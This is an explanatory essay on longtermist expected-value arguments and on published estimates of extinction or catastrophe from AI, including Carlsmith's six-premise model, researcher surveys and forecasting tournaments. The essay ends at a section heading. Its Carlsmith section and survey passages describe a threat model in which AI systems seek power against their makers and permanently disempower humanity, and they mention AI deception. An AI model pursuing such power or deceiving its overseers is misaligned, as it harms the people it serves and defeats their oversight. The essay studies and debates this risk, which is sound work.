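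In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could have descendants for another billion years.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned this into a calculation. If the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

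10⁹ people × 10⁷ centuries = 10¹⁶.

Reducing the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth as much as saving 10⁸ (100 million) lives for certain. If people settle other galaxies and future minds run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to at least 10⁵² lives. He gave that figure only a 1% chance of being right, but wrote that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. The correct product is 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰, so his figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. A reader who tried to repeat the calculation asked about the discrepancy in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. The error doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument, but it shows how easy it is to miss a large mistake when the numbers are this big.

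The calculation assumes that a life has the same value whenever someone lives it, and that adding a new person to the future is as good as saving an existing one. Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never being born would count mainly the deaths of those alive at the time.

Parfit's comparison also assumes that the population recovers from the first war. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* describes Alexandrie and Eden's objection that some lesser disasters might permanently reduce the population. If a disaster that kills 10% of people leaves every later generation 10% smaller, preventing it is worth as much as removing a 10% chance of extinction.

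### Comparing extinction prevention with bednets

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the best ways of helping the far future do much more good than the best ways of helping people now. They used insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, as their near-term benchmark. They also collected estimates of how many people might live in the future.

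| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with conscious computer minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way, with conscious computer minds | 10 trillion years | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously determines the expected number of future lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to that number, which makes the first row negligible.

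Even the first row makes the argument look strong. A billion dollars spent on bednets saves 250,000 lives. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, the same money saves as many lives in expectation if it reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 400 million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early searches for dangerous asteroids, in the 1980s and 1990s, cost about 14 cents per expected life saved.

The risk from asteroids is unusually easy to estimate, because astronomers can count them and calculate their orbits. The risk from engineered diseases is harder to estimate. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that misuse of biotechnology has between a 0.00016% and a 2% chance of causing extinction within a century, and that spending $250 billion would cut this risk by at least 1% of its size. With 10¹⁴ future lives, a 1% reduction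 would cost between $12.50 and $156,000 per life, so the spending could be far more or far less cost-effective than bednets. With 10¹⁸ lives, the higher figure falls to about $16.

The best opportunities may also run out. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is right.

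### Why the risk has to fall later

If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long enough to produce 10¹⁴ lives. These calculations leave this out because they treat the length of the future as separate from the size of the risk. The philosopher David Thorstad worked out the consequences in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century, with a century counting only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the world is

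v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, that equals only four centuries. At 0.1%, it equals 999.

Now suppose that an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets this century's value plus the expected value of all later ones:

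v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.

The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out because, when r is higher, the action is more likely to prevent extinction but the future it saves is shorter. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. An action that instead removes a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting the risk by one point is worth a twentieth of a century at 20% and half a century at 2%.

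The result changes completely if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century then brings an expected 10,000 centuries, so a 1% cut in the present risk is worth

0.01 × 0.10 × 10,000v = 10v.

If the risk stays constant, the same cut is worth 0.01v, a thousand times less. Thorstad calls the assumption that risk will fall the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan. The dangerous period also has to be short for the cut to be so valuable. The next table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes.

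| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad also considered a future in which each century is better than the one before. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth half a century if value grows in proportion to time, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. If value stays constant, making the same cut in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

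If v, the value of a century of human life, is 10 billion lives, a 1% cut in risk is still worth 100 million lives. But at a constant total risk of 20%, spending $250 billion against engineered disease costs between $25,000 and $313 million per life saved, and even the low end is more than bednets cost.

Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting risk to fall unconvincing. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. More unity between countries might help, since a world government would care about everyone's survival. But China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would make the danger less than seven times as important to them. Even for a country with 5%, the danger would become only twenty times as important, whereas a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a factor of 2,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued more precisely that richer societies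 gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction fear new technology. Countries may also leave the spending to one another. Thorstad does not assess the idea that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting a single power in charge.

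The best reply to Thorstad is that, to value the 1% cut more highly, people don't need to be confident that risk will fall. Someone who gives the falling-risk example a 1 in 1,000 chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the cut at about 0.02 centuries, twice the constant-risk figure. With a 1% chance, the value is 0.11 centuries. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an online version of the argument, thought a later risk of 0.01% per century was implausibly high because it leaves almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years. For an even chance of lasting Bostrom's billion years, humanity would have to keep the average risk below about 7 in 100 million per century.

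### How long the effects last

Tarsney approached the same problem by asking how long a good deed today keeps making a difference. He compared spending $1 million on public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out in the next thousand years.

He estimated the second option's effect by assuming that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this estimate is far too low and chose it to make the test hard for longtermism.

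Later events can wipe out the benefit. Another catastrophe might kill everyone anyway. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate k, the chance that the original act still matters after t years is e^(−kt), the same formula as a discount rate. If people stay on Earth and enjoy 6 billion years of healthy life each year, the expected benefit is approximately

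2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / k = 0.00012/k.

This exceeds 10,000 only if k is below about 1 in 80 million a year. Tarsney calls that threshold extremely demanding because the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed it.

In his other model, people start settling the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time. Adding up t³ × e^(−kt) over all future years gives 6/k⁴. For part of the range of k, a tenfold fall in k therefore makes the benefit 10,000 times larger.

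| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Benefit if people stay on Earth | Benefit if they settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

The benefits are multiples of those from the health programmes. With settlement, preventing extinction is the better option if the rate is below about 1 in 7,400 a year.

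Nobody knows the rate, so Tarsney also averaged over possibilities. If settlement has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a rate of 1 in a million or lower also has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability of both is 1 in a million. That is still enough to make the longtermist option worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes.

He concludes that longtermism survives the objection that the future is too hard to predict, if one is willing to maximise expected value even when the result depends on tiny probabilities. The case for longtermism is much weaker if humanity never leaves the Solar System. He also thinks it may make more sense to plan for thousands or millions of years than for billions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, nearly all the benefit arrives within the next one or two million years.

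The result also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. If $1 million reduced it by 1 in 10 billion, and life on Earth became a hundred times as valuable as today, preventing extinction would be the better use of the money at rates up to 0.6% a year, even without space travel. Both models depend on this effect, which nobody has measured.

### Cluelessness

Tarsney assumed that the spending would help at least slightly. Philosophers who write about cluelessness doubt that anyone can know even this. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Ordinary acts also change who meets whom and which children people have, so the person acting can't foresee most of the consequences.

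Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016) that the unknown distant effects of some acts cancel out in the expected value. When someone helps a stranger across the road, for example, there is no more reason to expect a distant disaster than a distant benefit. She thought other cases were harder. Saving children from malaria affects population, economic growth and politics, and there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad results, with no obvious way to weigh them.

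Work to prevent extinction has the same difficulty. A system for deflecting asteroids could save the Earth, but Thorstad notes that leading writers on extinction oppose developing one, because a military or mining project using it could also send an asteroid towards us. Suppose that a $1 million project will either lower or raise the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, it would save or lose 100,000 lives in expectation. The same money spent on bednets would save 250. The project beats bednets only if its chance of helping is above 50.125%, and it does more harm than good if the chance is below 50%, a difference too small for any forecaster to detect.

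Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) considers someone whose evidence supports a range of probabilities, such as 40% to 60%, instead of a single one. This person ranks one option above another only if it does better across the whole range. Mogensen concludes that they can't rank the project above or below the bednets. Once the bednets' own long-term effects are included, the person may not even be able to rank an anti-malaria charity above one that grants wishes to sick children.

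The strongest reply starts from the point that cluelessness gives no reason to return to funding bednets, because their distant effects are just as obscure. A donor still has to do something with the money, and a rule that doesn't rank the options doesn't help. Longtermists can look for projects whose long-term effects are more clearly good. For example, finding asteroids is much less dangerous than learning to move them. A donor who can't judge any project could fund research first.

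The reply works well for a few projects. It is less convincing for attempts to shape politics or technology over centuries, where people have little evidence of the direction in which their actions will change things. Tarsney notes that the accuracy of expert political forecasts in one well-known study fell towards chance after about five years but stayed above it, and that nobody has a useful set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead.

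### Tiny probabilities of vast value

An expected-value calculation may have gone wrong if a one-in-a-million possibility outweighs everything else in it. Bostrom illustrated this worry in 2009 with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises to repay his victim tomorrow with an enormous reward. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the highest expected value, however little the victim believes him. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning fanaticism.

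Tarsney estimated that the advantage of a typical longtermist project could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. He put the chance that people will build structures around stars to power vast numbers of conscious computer minds, if they settle space, at one in a million or more. An anonymous reviewer suggested that it might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Nobody has evidence that could settle a disagreement that large. An argument that yields a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ also has a far greater than 10⁻¹⁸ chance of containing a mistake, a point Ord and colleagues made about accident calculations.

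One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, as Bradley Monton has proposed. EPA similarly let analysts leave out events at Yucca Mountain with a yearly chance below 1 in 100 million. But the result depends on how people divide up the decision. In Tarsney's example, each $1 million changes humanity's chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which almost any threshold would exclude, while 500 billion such contributions change it by one percentage point. If every donor ignores their own contribution, together they ignore a change that nobody thinks is negligible. This is the same mistake as disregarding a population's total radiation dose because each person's share is small.

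Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have given a more general defence of giving weight to tiny probabilities. In their example, a person who is certain to save a million lives is offered a 99% chance of saving ten million instead. The trade looks good, and so does each further trade that multiplies the lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 3,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 8 in 100 trillion. To avoid accepting such a small chance, the person must either refuse some trade, however many more lives it offers for a slightly lower chance of success, or accept that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Both are hard to defend.

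This shows that rejecting fanaticism has drawbacks, but it doesn't show that anyone should pay the mugger. The chain of trades requires the number of lives to grow without limit, and a finite universe can hold only so many people. A person can reasonably stop trading once the promised number of lives is impossible. That limit doesn't rule out Greaves and MacAskill's larger futures. Tarsney, who has worked out his own rule for when people may ignore small probabilities, considers cases like his example borderline.

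The problem mostly disappears if the risk is as high as some people believe. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the catastrophe were extinction, and $250 billion could cut the risk by 1% of its size, the spending would save an expected 13 million of the people alive today, at about $19,000 each. That is more than it costs to save a life with bednets, but far less than the $10.4 million per predicted death implied by the NRC's example for radiation protection. The calculation depends on the estimate of one in six being roughly right and on the money working, but not on any assumptions about other galaxies or computer minds.

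## Probability estimates of extinction or catastrophe from AI

Ord's estimate of one in six covers existential catastrophe from every cause. Other researchers have tried to estimate the risk from advanced AI alone. A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is informally called their P(doom). Published estimates range from under 0.4% to 70%, partly because people disagree and partly because they are answering different questions. Some estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, some the chance that humanity ever loses control of its future, and some the chance of disaster within three years if governments do nothing.

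AI has never caused an extinction, so researchers can't estimate the probability from past cases. Instead, they break the path to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps, or they ask AI specialists and skilled forecasters for estimates.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate made by multiplying probabilities is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from its makers' might try to gain power and keep it. Carlsmith gave each premise in this argument a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were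 true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
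| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gave the third premise 40% because he thought testing would expose many faults before release and developers could limit what a system can do. He gave the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of humanity.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Expecting powerful AI to arrive sooner cannot explain the whole increase, because even if the first premise were certain, his estimates for the other five would multiply to only 7.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise or about routes to disaster that the premises do not cover.

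Small changes in the inputs have a large effect on the product. Six premises with a probability of 50% each give 1.6%, compared with 12% at 70% each and 53% at 90% each. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about.

Critics of this method point out that an analyst can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by adding steps. Someone who hesitates to give any single claim more than 80% will give ten claims together no more than about 11%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate the later ones. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, companies and regulators have failed to respond to warnings, which makes further failure more likely than it seems today. Carlsmith checked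 his result with a three-premise version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking about the original six premises.

His total is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if not all six premises are true. He would have added a percentage point or two for this. The estimate excludes deliberate harm by people using AI. He also noted reasons the estimate might be too high: detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

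### Why the typical result is lower than the average

Carlsmith used a single probability for each premise. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist, uses a range of probabilities for each one. The economist surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The survey's premises were much like Carlsmith's, but they had no 2070 deadline and assumed that someone invents human-level AI. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but the essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, and it concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

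A simpler case shows how the same answers can lead to both figures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events, and we think the probability of each is either 10% or 90% but have no idea which.

| Steps at 90% | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The average risk is 12.5%, the same as for three steps at 50% each. But there is an even chance that the risk is below 1%, because two low steps are enough to bring the product under that level, and only one combination in eight has a risk above the average. With six steps, at least one is more likely to be low, so the typical result falls even further below the average.

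The essay's further claim, that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate the risk, doesn't follow. Someone who has to decide today, without knowing which row of the table is true, faces a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. Although the typical figure is low, there is a one in eight chance that the risk is 73%. Using ranges instead of single numbers leaves the average unchanged as long as the steps vary independently.

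The essay makes a better case for research into which situation we are in. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5%. A government that knew only the average risk would buy it. A government that knew which situation it was in would save its money half the time and have much stronger reasons to act in the worst case.

It is also doubtful that the steps are independent. If AI systems turn out to be easy to control, several of Carlsmith's later premises become less likely at once. If the probabilities of the three steps in the example are always all high or all low, the average risk rises from 12.5% to 36.5%. The essay acknowledges that its result holds only under particular assumptions about how the steps fit together.

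### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which was sent to people who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 15% of them, or 2,778 people, took part. Each received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

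| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways combined. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave higher probabilities than those asked about AI advances in general. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between the groups' answers, not within any individual's. This looks like the familiar tendency to judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one.

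Wording affected answers much more elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates who first saw the odds of some rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower than those who did not. AI researchers probably have firmer views than the graduates did, but nobody has tested how much seeing the same odds would change their estimates.

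AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the extinction result by noting that four versions of the question, including one about the overall effects of advanced AI, all produced medians of 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that the typical respondent did not consider the danger negligible. It doesn't show that 5% is accurate, since the respondents could all be wrong in the same direction. They also disagreed widely, which is why the means are so far above the medians.

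Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in January 2024 reported a survey's result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, so the chance of extinction alone should be lower.

AI Impacts published its next survey round in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The organisers invited 19,874 people, and about 10% replied. After removing people invited by mistake, the organisers had 1,580 respondents.

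The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many people probably give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. Across the three versions combined, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If a couple of dozen of them had given a lower number, the median would have been below 10%.

The nine in ten who did not reply could matter more. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the 51% among respondents would correspond to about 34% of all those invited. If they were half as likely, it would correspond to about 68%. AI Impacts points out that 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey finished it, which rules out a large bias from people giving up halfway but not from people who never opened it. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented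 too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the organisers used to choose whom to invite.

### How the choice of people changes the answer

Groups selected in other ways give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people at a Harvard talk on the subject, who answered nearly the same question before the talk began. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. The wording also differed slightly, and AI had advanced for two more years.

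Current and former staff at AI companies publicly gave high estimates in 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

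Hubinger's figure is similar to Carlsmith's but covers a much shorter period. A steady risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 40% between 2022 and 2070. These people know the technology well, but they spoke as individuals, and journalists are more likely to report frightening numbers.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) posed the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got an answer of about 10%. This only weakly supports the human median, because language models are trained on text written by people, probably including news about these surveys. Agreement among 241 models is also much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 people who had worked on the problem separately.

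### Superforecasters and specialists

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which later ran the survey on nuclear war, brought together AI experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For months they estimated long-term risks and tried to change each other's minds, with prizes for persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report the participants' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

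| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is eight times the superforecasters', compared with five times in the nuclear war survey. The 2026 study of AI risks described below gives the tournament forecasters' estimate as roughly 3%, but that was the experts' median.

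The tournament's report concluded that "few minds were changed", which is surprising if each side respected the other's judgement. A typical superforecaster who gave the experts' figure a one in four chance of being right would have moved from 0.38% to about 1%. A typical expert who gave the superforecasters' figure the same chance would have moved from 3% to 2.3%. Together, these changes would have reduced the gap from a factor of eight to just over two. A later study by the institute traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

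Accurate short-term forecasts would not settle who was right about 2100. Correctly predicting how fast AI improves shows skill relevant to Carlsmith's first premise, the arrival of powerful systems, but it is little evidence about whether such systems will seek power or whether people could stop them. A group could therefore underestimate AI progress and still be right that extinction is unlikely, though its low estimate would deserve less trust if it had assumed that AI would advance slowly.

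Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring can hardly detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Showing with 95% confidence that the forecaster who reports the true probabilities is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

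That result depends on the mix of questions. A test made up entirely of rare events would reveal exaggeration much sooner. If a forecaster correctly gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Organisers could set such a test with events like dam failures or bank collapses, but it would be difficult to show that someone who judges those risks well also judges AI risk well.

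### Catastrophes within five years

Some estimates cover smaller disasters and nearer dates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts judged 24 risks, from false information to AI-assisted weapons, over the five years to late 2030.

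The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Among the most severe risks, the highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. Assuming practical safeguards, the experts still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

These figures sound more alarming than the tournament's, but they use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted any harm that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does civilisation-scale damage, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figures, would qualify on cost alone. Two experts could therefore give the same probability with one thinking of financial losses and the other of mass deaths.

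The 24 answers are also hard to combine. If the risks were independent, and 18 had a 10% chance and six had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 89%. But the risks overlap, since a weapon designed with AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. At the other extreme, if every catastrophe involved dangerous capabilities, the chance would be 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Most of these predictions can be checked within a few years, though, unlike a forecast for 2100.

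| Estimate | Outcome | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI, once invented | any date | 1.6% headline, 18.7% from average answers |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similar disempowerment | any date | 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts' 2024 round | Extinction or similar disempowerment | any date | 10% (median) |
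| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction | by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar, from dangerous capabilities | by late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

### The case against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that none of these extinction estimates is reliable enough to guide public policy. They say that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that an estimate has no authority unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. They think a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a trusted theory or personal judgement.

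People have tried to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, none of these is relevant to the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Insurers have much closer comparisons. Their estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% if they chose a different set of similar drivers, which they can tolerate. Political forecasters have looser comparisons than insurers, but when they estimated whether Greece would leave the euro, they could still look at failed negotiations or at countries that had left other international agreements.

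When a risk comes from a physical system, a theory can take the place of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one will hit. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by comparing the computing power of machines with that of the brain, but that comparison is uncertain and has no bearing on whether humans would lose control of AI.

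The remaining basis for these estimates is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The tournament participants wrote down their reasons, and most were speculation anyone could offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Averaging many guesses helps only if their errors differ, and people who choose to work on AI or to forecast existential risks may all tend to take the danger seriously.

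They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. One common rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gave zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to avoid very low numbers. But such rules reward forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. In the three-step example, that average is 12.5%, although the risk is probably lower. The average is the right figure for someone who must act without further information, so reporting it doesn't really inflate the estimate.

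Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in autumn 2026, when these probabilities were attracting unprecedented public attention. In a new preface, they wrote that the estimates were no more rigorous than in 2024. They added that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead and that they favour quantitative forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel. He and Kapoor expect forecasts to work better for events such as changes in the labour market, where forecasters can build a track record.

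### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

A reader who commented on the 2024 essay replied that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies raise it. They recommend policies that help even if the danger is negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that help if the danger is great.

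Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk from AI. They argue that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This principle is reasonable for deciding who has to justify a law, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. It also treats continued AI development as the default, whereas someone who might die in a catastrophe could ask the developers to justify imposing that risk.

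Another reply is that a government which does nothing is also relying on a probability. Carlsmith makes a version of this point when he writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would remove 1% of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people. If p is the probability of that catastrophe, the expected number of lives saved is

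0.01 × p × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 × p.

The NRC's example threshold for radiation implies spending $10.4 million to prevent a death. If the government would pay that much, the safeguard is worth buying whenever p is above about 1 in 83,000, which is far below every estimate in the last table. A government that accepts these assumptions but doesn't buy the safeguard is acting as if p were lower than about 1 in 83,000.

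The threshold depends heavily on the other inputs, which weakens the reply. At $4,000 per life, the cost of saving someone with bednets, p would have to exceed 3.1%, which is more than either group's median in the tournament. The government might also doubt that the safeguard would remove 1% of the risk, or fear that it would add to the danger by driving research into secrecy. We therefore can't infer the government's estimate of p from its decision not to buy the safeguard, but the government has still made some judgement about the danger and the remedy together, and the public can reasonably ask what it was.

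Carlsmith gives a more modest reason for using numbers. He thinks his percentages communicate better than phrases like "significant risk" and help people find out where they disagree. Two people who both say the danger is serious may discover that one expects AI to be hard to control, while the other expects control to be easy but thinks careless companies will not bother. This works even if the total is unreliable and people interpret it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, and say they would reserve the word for a figure about a thousand times lower.

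A second reader of the essay asked what people assume about precautions when they give a P(doom). Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact as if nobody would try to deflect it, then work out how much a deflection system would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. A low estimate might therefore mean that the danger is small, or that the forecaster expects people to work hard to prevent it. In the second case, cutting safety spending because the estimate was low would make the estimate wrong. Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by stating the conditions they assume, as Marcus Williams reportedly did, or by giving separate figures with and without safeguards, as the experts in the Delphi study did.

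## What AI companies, regulators and economists do with risk estimates

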